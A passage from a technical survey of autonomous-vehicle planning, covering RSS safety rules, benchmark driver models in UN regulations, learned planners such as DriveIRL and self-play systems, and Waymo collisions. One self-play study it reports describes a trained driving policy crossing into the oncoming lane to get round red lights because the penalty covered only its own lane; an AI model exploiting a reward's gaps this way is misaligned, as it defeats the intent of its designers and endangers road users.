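They prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front stays within the braking limit and doesn't reverse. No crash can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response, so the following car either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about moving systems, to confirm the result for movement along a lane.

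Sideways movement has a similar formula, with an extra margin for the small wobbles of normal driving. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it. Suppose they are driving straight in neighbouring lanes, with a response time of one second and limits of 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking. Each can drift 12.5 centimetres, so they need 25 centimetres between them plus the margin. A planner that avoided the full reachable set would need far more room.

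Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and prove that no collision can occur if everyone complies. For a single RSS car among ordinary drivers, they promise only that it will not cause a crash. Others may still hit it, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it.

### Turning left without a belief

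In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller adapted RSS to junctions without traffic lights. A car turning across oncoming traffic must always be able to stop before the crossing point or cross safely. Crossing counts as safe if the oncoming car could stop with gentle braking, or if the turning car would be clear before the oncoming car could arrive, even if the oncoming driver accelerated.

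Suppose gentle braking means 3 m/s². An oncoming car at 20 m/s needs 20² / 6 ≈ 67 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle may turn if the other car is at least that far from the crossing point when the ego vehicle enters it. At 10 m/s the distance is only 17 metres. Slowing still affects the decision, but only because a slower car needs less distance to stop. The calculation is the same whether the driver is yielding or slowing for a speed bump, the case that the belief-based planner handled wrongly in the earlier example.

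The rule also excludes useful evidence. If the oncoming car is 50 metres away at 20 m/s and its driver flashes the headlights to let the ego vehicle through, the ego vehicle must still wait for the car to slow down.

### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other. The engineering association IEEE took a step towards this with its standard IEEE 2846-2022, which lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model has to allow for, such as a leading vehicle braking. But the standard does not set numerical limits, so one developer could assume braking of 5 m/s² and another 8 m/s².

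The United Nations (2020) went further in Regulation 157, which has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An annex contains models of a "competent and careful" driver. If the model driver would avoid a crash, the automated system should avoid it too. Otherwise the crash counts as unpreventable, and the system only has to make it less severe.

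Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how one of these models responds when another car cuts in:

- It ignores the other car until that car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
- It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking.
- It brakes only if the cars would otherwise meet in less than 2 seconds.
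- Its braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres before the speeds are equal. A cut-in is therefore preventable only if it begins more than 21 metres ahead. If the regulation gave the model driver a total reaction time of 0.5 seconds instead of 1.15, the boundary would be 14.5 metres, and automated cars would have to avoid more crashes.

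Olleja and colleagues tested the models on 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in the United States. They removed each driver's braking from the recording so that the car continued at constant speed, then put a model in control. The model above generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed three times. The regulation's other model, the *Fuzzy Safety Model*, braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements.

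The case selection favoured the human drivers, since all 38 had avoided a crash and none was distracted. Even so, a benchmark driver that crashes where ordinary people braked in time is a poor standard of competence. A benchmark can also be too cautious, and a manufacturer that copied such a benchmark would build a car that brakes whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts.

The Fuzzy Safety Model came from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which compares it with RSS and two models from the regulation. Those three either don't react or brake fully, whereas careful people often slow gently before a situation becomes urgent. In the comparison, such anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable crashes, and the Fuzzy Safety Model was the best of the four at classifying real traffic. However, the model's own developers ran the comparison,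 and Olleja and colleagues' near-crashes were a harder test.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted much broader rules, which cover fully driverless cars in cities as well as on motorways (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The binding version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The European Union, Japan and South Korea use this type of regulation, while the United States and China belong to a parallel agreement whose version is not binding (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

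Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring of cars in use. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they define the careful driver, using a model of a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or both. The guidance would not favour any of these approaches.

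This lets manufacturers improve on the models in Regulation 157, but it is not the common set of numbers that Mobileye's researchers asked for. Their no-collision proof requires compatible limits. If one company sets its cars' following distance by assuming that nobody brakes harder than 5 m/s², and another company's cars sometimes brake at 8 m/s², both could obey their own version of RSS and still collide.

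Experts were also still discussing which road users the rules should cover. At a meeting in May 2026, they considered a proposal to include animals in the definition. The draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car should have to respond to insects.

### Taking the limits from human driving

Wang, Fernandez and Stiller chose some of their limits by measuring how people drive. They analysed 4,057 crossings in inD, a set of recordings from German junctions. For each one, they calculated the margin between when the driver could have cleared the crossing point and the earliest the other car could have arrived there. This margin was more than half a second in 81.4% of cases and more than one second in 61.6%. Any margin above zero is enough to prevent a collision, but they chose half a second so that the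 other driver would not feel endangered.

*SafeCast* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts traffic using RSS distances but estimates some of the limits separately for each scene. To avoid unnecessary caution, it infers maximum braking and acceleration from the recent movements of nearby vehicles. This may help prediction, but it would be a dangerous way to set a following distance, because a driver's recent braking shows only what they have needed to do so far. If the driver ahead had never braked harder than 3 m/s², the safe distance in the earlier example would fall to about 15 metres. The same driver might brake at 8 m/s² to avoid a child, and the car behind would then need 56.5 metres.

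*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns from real driving how people divide responsibility for avoiding each other in different scenes. The method then requires each vehicle to do its share, which is less cautious than assuming that the other driver will do nothing. But it can also learn unfair habits, such as leaving cyclists to get out of the way if drivers in the data usually did so.

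### A learned planner inside fixed rules

RSS forbids some actions but does not choose among the rest, so a planner can use inferred goals to make that choice. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller gave their car a few basic options at a junction, including stopping, passing and several styles of approach. For each option, the car simulates many futures in which the other road users have different intentions and hidden vehicles may appear. It scores the results for risk, progress, comfort and politeness, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. The researchers fitted the weights to recorded human driving, so that the option closest to what a person did would score highest.

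A wrong guess about someone's goal can therefore make the car drive slowly or rudely, but it can't make the car break the RSS limits. In simulation, the learned planner drove more like a human than fixed rules did and better balanced efficiency, comfort, politeness and how safe the ride felt. Wang (2024), in *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, also reports running the key part of the system on real cars, on a test track and on the road.

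Under the strict rules, the car would have waited forever at a junction with a badly blocked view, because it could never see far enough to be sure of crossing safely. The researchers added an option to creep forward at about 1 m/s, even into the crossing point, until the car could see more. They regard this as safe under RSS, but it relaxes the condition that the car must otherwise meet before crossing. Wang found another way to reduce the waiting, by having the car remember which hidden stretches of road were recently empty. Another vehicle can't suddenly appear in the middle of such a stretch, so the car has fewer possibilities to guard against.

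### When someone breaks the rules

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow RSS exactly at all times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for this with their fifth rule. If a neighbouring driver keeps moving into the car's lane, the car must brake or swerve to avoid a crash if it can do so without endangering anyone else. To choose a manoeuvre, the car assumes the other driver will carry on as they are.

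RSS therefore falls back on a fairly crude prediction when someone breaks the rules. The rule also applies only once the situation is dangerous. RSS gives a driver who has been weaving for the past minute the same distance as everyone else, whereas a planner with a belief over β, or one that learns each driver's range of control, would already be leaving that driver more room.

### Pedestrians and priority

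The rules for pedestrians depend heavily on who has priority. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, where someone standing in the road might start walking in any direction. Assuming a response time of half a second and limits of 2 m/s² on the pedestrian's acceleration and braking, the car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away. On a faster road with a pavement, the car has priority and may assume that people on the pavement will stay there, but it must still brake if someone steps out while it has room to stop.

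That last rule would have applied in Tempe, where Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg while it still had ample room to stop. RSS would have required the car to brake for her, whatever goal its software assigned her. But RSS takes each road user's position and speed from the rest of the software. That software often treated Herzberg as static, so RSS would have applied the rule using the wrong speed.

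Where pedestrians have priority, the top speed assumed for them strongly affects how the car must drive. For zebra crossings, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller assume that a pedestrian can instantly reach 5.02 m/s, the 99th percentile in the German recordings. They dismissed the maximum, 15.07 m/s, as an obvious outlier. At 5.02 m/s, someone two metres from the car's path could be in it within 0.4 seconds. A car at 13 m/s travels five metres in that time, so it would have to slow down well before the crossing. If the car had priority, it could pass the same person at full speed. If it estimated whether the person meant to cross, it could adjust its speed more gradually.

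### Hidden road users

A car that planned for everything that might be hidden from view would never pull out onto a main road, because however far it could see, a vehicle just out of view might be travelling fast enough to hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues solve this by limiting the speed that the car has to expect of hidden road users. For example, it may assume that nobody will suddenly run out from behind a parked car. This assumption can be wrong, since children do run out, but without it the car would have to crawl along every street with parked cars.

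Blocked views can also lead to a crash for which nobody is responsible under RSS. Suppose a car is following another on a motorway at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the follower could not see. At 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s², the follower would need 45 metres to stop, more than many drivers leave. Under RSS, the follower could assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead, and the leader, which broke that rule, was not in the collision.

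### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, and points out that the boundary between the two depends on what a society accepts. The permission allows a car to merge in dense traffic, but also to take risks for which someone else would be to blame. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light as a car approaches on green. The car may continue at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

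Suppose the pedestrian is a child chasing a ball, and the car estimates a 1% chance that the child will run out. If a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 units and slowing down as a loss of 5, continuing has an expected loss of 10, so a planner that minimises expected loss would slow down. RSS doesn't require the car to slow down, because it assigns fault without weighing harm, but a developer can add a planner that uses beliefs to drive more carefully than the rules require. The planner could not use those beliefs to go closer than RSS allows, however high its estimate of the chance that the other person would give way.

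## DriveIRL in Las Vegas, 2022, and later planners trained on human driving

RSS rules out dangerous manoeuvres but doesn't specify which of the remaining ones is good driving. Engineers usually rank those with a scoring formula they tune by hand, but a change that helps in one situation often makes the driving worse in another. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) instead learned the formula from a skilled human driver. Their planner, DriveIRL, drove a car for the self-driving company Motional in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip.

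The Berkeley group used inverse reinforcement learning to infer what other drivers want, while DriveIRL uses it to learn how the ego vehicle should drive and never infers anyone else's goal. Many of the larger learned planners that followed also have no list of goals, which raises the question of whether a car needs one.

### Generate, filter, score

At each planning step, DriveIRL does four things:

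1. It generates 50 to 150 candidate paths along its route. Each has a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and leads back to the middle of the lane if the car has drifted.
2. It removes the candidates that fail a simple safety check.
3. A neural network scores the rest.
4. The car follows the candidate with the highest score.

The only learned part of DriveIRL is a small network, with about 88,700 adjustable numbers, that scores each path on six features: the time to a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the road user ahead, the greatest jerk, the greatest sideways acceleration, how smoothly the path continues the car's last second of motion, and how well it keeps to the speed limit. The noisily rational formula turns the scores into probabilities, and training makes the human driver's choice as probable as possible, as in the Berkeley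 experiments. Since DriveIRL sums over a finite list of candidate paths, it doesn't need the Berkeley group's approximation.

The human's exact path is rarely among the candidates, so Phan-Minh and colleagues used the nearest candidate that passed the safety check as the training target. When they left out the check at this stage, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. A path can be very close to a careful driver's and still be unsafe, and without the check the network learns to prefer paths like it.

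The demonstrations were about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas, split into 182,032 clips of 11 seconds each. The researchers removed lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic well. Nearly 90% of what remained was driving straight ahead. To stop routine driving from dominating the training, they gave less weight to choices that the network already predicted confidently. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.9 counted for 1% of its normal weight, and one with a probability of 0.3 counted for 49%.

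### What the filter assumes about other road users

The safety check simulates the car following a candidate path for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², with the braking building up at 3.5 m/s³. Meanwhile, every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the simulated gap to the road user ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres, the check rejects the path.

This resembles the RSS following distance, with different numbers. If both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), the filter requires a gap of about 35 metres. If the leader instead brakes at 8 m/s², a car that kept to its gentle braking would need about 53 metres. With a 35-metre gap, it could just avoid a collision by braking at 5 m/s² after the first second, so the assumption about the leader's braking can be wrong without causing a crash. But the filter checks only the road user ahead, so it doesn't protect the car from a driver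 in the next lane who has yet to start cutting in.

The scoring network relies on separate predictions, in which cars follow the *Intelligent Driver Model*, a formula for how drivers keep their distance from the vehicle in front, and pedestrians keep a constant velocity. The researchers also chose a cautious setting so that the planner would not predict that stationary cars will speed up. This is sensible when the stationary car is in front, but optimistic when a taxi outside a hotel is about to pull out, because the predicted time to collision is the same as for a parked taxi. The human demonstrator may have slowed for such taxis, but none of the six features would let the network learn why.

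Other people's goals therefore affect DriveIRL only through these simple predictions and the features calculated from them. It doesn't track the probability that the taxi has a particular goal, so it can't raise that probability as the taxi's wheels begin to turn.

### DriveIRL in simulation and on the Strip

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the planner on 3,000 recorded ten-second scenarios. The "deviation" column shows how far each planner strayed from what the human driver did.

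| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress score | Deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.971 | 2.20 |
| DriveIRL without filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.986 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.987 | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.902 | 3.96 |

The filter made the car safer but slightly reduced its progress. The learned score mostly made the driving more human, since the hand-written Intelligent Driver Model had nearly as few collisions but strayed about twice as far from the demonstrations. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react, so some of the collisions might not have happened in real traffic. Even crude predictions of other people's motion were essential, since removing time to collision from the features raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5% in a separate test.

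On the Strip, a trained operator sat in the car and took over in construction zones, at bus stops and for emergency vehicles. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened two more times because it behaved badly. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. These drives show that the planner could handle cut-ins and sudden braking on a real road, but they are very weak evidence about the filter. At the unfiltered rate of two interventions for bad behavior in 8.8 miles, a 6.9-mile run would have about a one-in-five chance of having none.

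### Imitation on an unfamiliar road

A planner trained on demonstrations learns what people do in the recorded situations. Its small errors can lead it into situations that weren't recorded, where it makes larger errors. DriveIRL limits this by steering every candidate trajectory back to the lane centre and by training from slightly wrong starting positions, but neither method helps on a road that isn't in the recordings.

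In *Robust Imitative Planning* (2019), Tigas, Filos and colleagues at Oxford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon looked for a way to detect such situations. They started with a neural network that learns, without a reward function, how likely an expert is to drive any given path. In a familiar scene, the most probable path is usually a good one, but in a strange scene the network may assign a high probability to a path that leads off the road.

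Their remedy is to train several networks on the same demonstrations. The networks agree where the data taught them what to do, and tend to disagree elsewhere because nothing forced them to agree. If qₖ(path) is the probability that network k gives to a path, the disagreement about that path is

u(path) = variance over k of log qₖ(path)

The planner then combines the networks' opinions by one of two rules, in each case with an added term for reaching the destination:

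- worst case: choose the path that maximises the lowest log qₖ(path)
- averaging: choose the path that maximises the average log qₖ(path)

Suppose a car that has never seen a roundabout can either drive straight over the central island or go slowly round it.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
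| Round it | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A planner with only the first network drives over the island. A planner that averages all three networks does the same, because the two confident networks outweigh the third. A planner that uses the worst-case rule drives around the island. "Worst" here means the network least favourable to a plan, not the most dangerous thing another driver could do. Robust Imitative Planning guards against gaps in the car's own training and does not calculate other road users' goals.

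In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues trained the planners in one simulated town and tested them on kinds of road that the town lacked. The table shows how often the planners reached their destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
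| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most favourable network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Averaging | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Averaging across the networks did about as well as the worst-case rule, so most of the benefit came from using several networks rather than from assuming the worst. Scoring each path by the network that rated it highest did very badly on roundabouts. But even the best planner failed on more than half of its roundabout runs, and the demonstrator was the simulator's own rule-based driver, which is probably easier to imitate than a person.

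Filos and colleagues also examined 50 crashes for each method and found that disagreement among the networks four seconds beforehand helped to predict them, while a single network's confidence did not. They therefore had an expert take over when disagreement passed a threshold, and the planner learned from the new demonstration. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. A car without a driver would need some other fallback. The networks can also all be wrong together, because they learned from the same recordings. If no recorded pedestrian ever crossed away from a crosswalk, every network might confidently predict that the next pedestrian won't.

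### Predicting everyone's motion together

A more direct way to reduce unfamiliar situations is to record more driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers at Waymo, a driverless taxi company. That is about 800 times as much as DriveIRL had.

Their models work much like language models. They divide motion into *tokens*, each representing a small movement, and predict the next token for eight road users at once:

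P(all future movements | scene) = ∏ P(movements at step t | scene, all earlier movements)

Each model takes the past five seconds as input and predicts the next eleven. At every step, each road user's predicted movement depends on what all eight have done so far, including in the steps already predicted. If the model predicts that one car edges into a junction, it can then predict that another slows for it. No one programs yielding into the model, and it has no variable for a goal. The planner draws many samples of what might happen. An oncoming car may stop in some and drive through in others.

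Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. Prediction error fell steadily as they used more computing power for training. When computing power increased tenfold, the best results came from making the model about 4.3 times larger and training it on 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which makes them easier to run in a car.

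The error seemed to be approaching a floor, which they represented by adding a constant:

error = a × (computing power)ᵇ + floor, with b negative

The researchers mainly suspect causes such as overlapping training examples and a limited description of each scene, which included positions and speeds, for example, but not where a pedestrian was looking. Another possible cause is objective uncertainty. If an oncoming driver hasn't shown whether they will yield, even the best model can only give each outcome a probability.

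They then retrained the models to output only the ego vehicle's path and tested them as planners in simulation. These planners no longer explicitly predicted what other people would do. Each one sampled 128 possible paths and chose the one closest on average to the others, with a bonus for progress. Choosing one path avoids averaging two different manoeuvres. Failures also fell as training increased. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the result is evidence of more human-like driving but does not show that crashes fell.

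They also compared learning from demonstrations by Waymo's own vehicle with learning from the recorded motion of other traffic. For learning to drive the vehicle, ten miles of watching others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. Waymo's sensors made all the recordings, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

*PV-WM* (2026) describes several other joint predictors that build in more structure. M2I first predicts an influencer and then how another road user reacts, much like the leader and follower in the Berkeley planner. GameFormer refines its predictions in rounds based on game theory. *PV-WM* itself adds the movement of a pedestrian's body, whereas the earlier models treated a pedestrian as a single moving object. Body movement could supply some of the early signs that confidence-aware prediction lacked, such as a turn before stepping off the kerb.

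Any of these models can mislead a planner that uses it to predict reactions. Suppose drivers in the recordings usually turned left only after an oncoming driver nodded or flashed their headlights, and the data didn't capture those signals. The model would learn that oncoming cars stop when somebody starts to turn. The planner could then wrongly treat starting to turn as the cause of their stopping.

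### Self-play without demonstrations

Recordings can't show how people would react to manoeuvres that nobody has tried. In self-play, a network learns without recordings, by driving in simulated traffic where copies of itself control the other road users. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a network this way in a simulator called Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. This cost under $8,000, based on their estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

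Each copy of the network receives its own destination and reward weights. Some copies' weights put a lot of emphasis on red lights and others' hardly any, and a few copies will drive against the traffic. A copy can observe the others' positions and speeds, but not their destinations or weights. Throughout training, the network therefore has to drive without knowing the other drivers' objectives, and a manoeuvre that works only if the other driver is considerate will often be penalised.

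In one test the planner faced almost the same left turn as in the earlier example. It turned when the oncoming car yielded and waited when it didn't. Because the network has no memory, it can respond to a car's present speed but can't accumulate evidence over several slight slowings, as a planner that updates a belief can.

The network trained without any human data and beat the best previous planners on three standard driving tests. In 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions. The researchers judged that it could have avoided five of them. When all the simulated drivers had cautious reward weights, each averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. People in the United States drive about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but the two figures are hardly comparable because the simulated drivers all shared one network, so each was surrounded by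 others that had learned the same habits.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were a tenth of the size and scored about 30 out of 100 on a test where Gigaflow's had scored 93. The failures they describe show how driving learned through self-play can differ from human driving. The networks learned to make cars avoid each other without learning who has priority. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line changed the outcome only once.

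The car stopped in 39% of cases when a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, and drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15% of cases when one was already crossing. At some junctions, it crossed into the oncoming lane to get round a red light, because the simulated penalty applied only to its own lane. It also depended too much on others' cooperation. In some overtaking manoeuvres, the car and an oncoming vehicle both braked and stayed stopped, blocking each other.

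A small amount of human driving can correct some of this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate recorded drivers, then used it as an anchor:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × difference between the anchor's choices and the new network's

The penalty discourages strange driving habits, while self-play teaches the network to reach its destination without crashing. In tests, each network drove among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving.

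| Training | Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of demonstrations cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, although the car left the road more often. Sixty times as much data made little difference. But the simulator also took every road user's starting position and destination from Waymo's recordings, so the method used more information about human driving than the half hour of demonstrations contained. The replayed drivers couldn't react to the car, so the test shows that it fits in with what people did but doesn't show whether people could drive comfortably around it.

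Researchers disagree about how closely self-play should follow human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as its guide, because a network that only maximises reward may be unpredictable to people. *TerraZero* (2026) uses no demonstrations and argues that imitation keeps self-play close to the recordings when it could explore further. *SHRED* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for moving pedestrians with the same steering equations as cars, which prevents them from stepping sideways. *SHRED* gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles separate rewards, goals and ways of moving. Most of these systems receive exact positions from the simulator, but *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to networks that drive from simulated camera images.

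### Are explicit goals still needed?

The companies building self-driving cars disagree about how much of the reasoning to leave to one network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing *end-to-end* systems, in which a network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems but they did not meet its safety standard. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards favour the company with the longest record.

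One argument for end-to-end driving is that people are bad at writing down what matters. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes that separate modules were much easier to debug, but says that "codifying human values was really difficult". Lists of road users' goals have the same problem. Uber's engineers left crossing away from a crosswalk off their list of pedestrian goals, but a network trained on enough recordings of jaywalkers would not have needed them to list it.

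Waymo's position is closer to this than the dispute suggests. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model, trained end to end, that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own path. The model also outputs objects and road features in a form that engineers and other software can check. So the companies disagree mainly about whether to keep these intermediate results, and neither design centres on an explicit list of goals.

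Errors are harder to explain when a planner produces no intermediate results. Uber's logs recorded the goals its software had assigned, so investigators of the Tempe crash could see what Uber had to change. A network that outputs only steering leaves no such record. Engineers can still experiment on it, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did when they deleted each nearby road user in turn to see whether the network's decision changed. This shows which road users affected the decision, but not what the network predicted they would do.

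A joint predictor is easier to inspect because engineers can sort its samples. If the oncoming car yields in 70 samples out of 100, the model in effect assigns a 70% probability to yielding. Baniodeh and colleagues similarly grouped 64 samples into 12 typical paths, each with a probability. People can therefore label goals after the predictions are made, without having to list them beforehand.

Rare behaviour is the harder problem because a planner that relies on sampled predictions can miss it. Even with a perfectly accurate predictor, 128 samples have a 28% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour whose probability is 1%, and an 88% chance of missing one whose probability is 0.1%. A contingency game guards against every goal on its list, however unlikely. Training data also contains few dangerous encounters. Self-play can add more, but only the kinds that its simulated drivers produce.

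Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a second AI-based system checks every path the main model proposes and blocks those that exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision. The company also uses a slower model that combines vision and language to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, and simulates rare events with surrounding traffic that reacts.

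Such a checker can enforce a speed limit without knowing what anyone wants, but to decide whether a path risks a collision, it has to assume something about where other road users will go. DriveIRL's filter made that assumption explicit, so anyone can see that it covers a car ahead braking at 3.5 m/s² but not one braking at 8 m/s². Waymo does not specify in its post what its checker assumes. If the checker learned from much the same data as the main model, both could fail on the same rare behaviour. A short list of dangerous goals, or a limit on how others can move, is therefore still useful in the checker even if the main model does not need one.

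## Waymo, 2016 to 2026: wrong predictions, caution and assertiveness on public roads

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company in late 2016. It has tested its assumptions about other road users on public roads for longer than its competitors. Some of its best-documented failures came from misjudging what another vehicle would do. Others were unrelated to other road users' goals, though they can look similar on video.

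### A bus that kept going

On 14 February 2016 a Google test car was in the right-hand lane of El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, preparing to turn right. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the company's accident report. The car had moved to the right side of the lane to get past traffic at a red light, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. When the light turned green, the car let a few vehicles in the queue beside it pass, then started back towards the middle of the lane as a bus came up from behind. The car hit the side of the bus at less than 2 mph, while the bus was doing about 15 mph. Nobody reported an injury.

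The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror about three seconds earlier and expected it to slow or stop. Google indicated that the software had predicted the same. Google also guessed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay where it was. The company accepted "some responsibility" because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved.

At 15 mph a bus covers about 20 metres in three seconds, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² would stop it in 11 metres, so the driver could have either yielded or kept going. Better measurements of the bus's position would not have shown which the driver would do, so this was a failure to infer the driver's goal.

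The car could still have avoided a collision after guessing wrong, because at 2 mph it could have stopped within about 15 centimetres. If it began with a 70% belief that the bus would yield, and each second that the bus held its speed divided the odds by four, as in the left-turn example, that belief would have dropped to about 3.5% after three seconds. Google didn't explain in its statement why the car kept moving. The bus may have slowed a little before the impact, which would have made the evidence less clear.

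In its monthly report for February 2016, Google said it had run thousands of variations of the encounter in simulation and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. Uber's software in Tempe also tied predictions to the type of vehicle, but here the prediction is a starting probability that the software can still revise based on how the bus moves. A modest adjustment might have made no difference. With the numbers from the left-turn example, creeping forward is better than waiting whenever the chance of yielding is above 25%, so the car would still have moved forward if the estimate had been lowered from 70% to 40%. The car would also have needed to stop once the bus failed to slow.

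### Two collisions with the same pickup

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along a central turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it travelled at a constant angle to the truck and stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

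Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo did not specify what the software had predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction its body or wheels pointed, as a vehicle with a driver would. If a vehicle moves at 10 m/s and a model misjudges its direction by 20°, the predicted position after two seconds is nearly 7 metres too far to one side, which is enough to make an occupied lane look as if it is about to clear.

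The pickup had no driver, and the tow truck determined where it went. A longer list of drivers' goals would not have helped unless it included being towed. But the error should have been easy to notice, because the pickup kept moving in a way that didn't match its orientation. A planner with a belief over β would have lowered its confidence in the prediction and left more room. Even extending the pickup's measured motion in a straight line would probably have been enough.

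The second collision shows a risk that human drivers create less often. Two cars with the same software are likely to misread an odd vehicle in the same way, whereas a second human driver may well read it correctly. An error that seems very rare can therefore recur as soon as another car from the fleet arrives.

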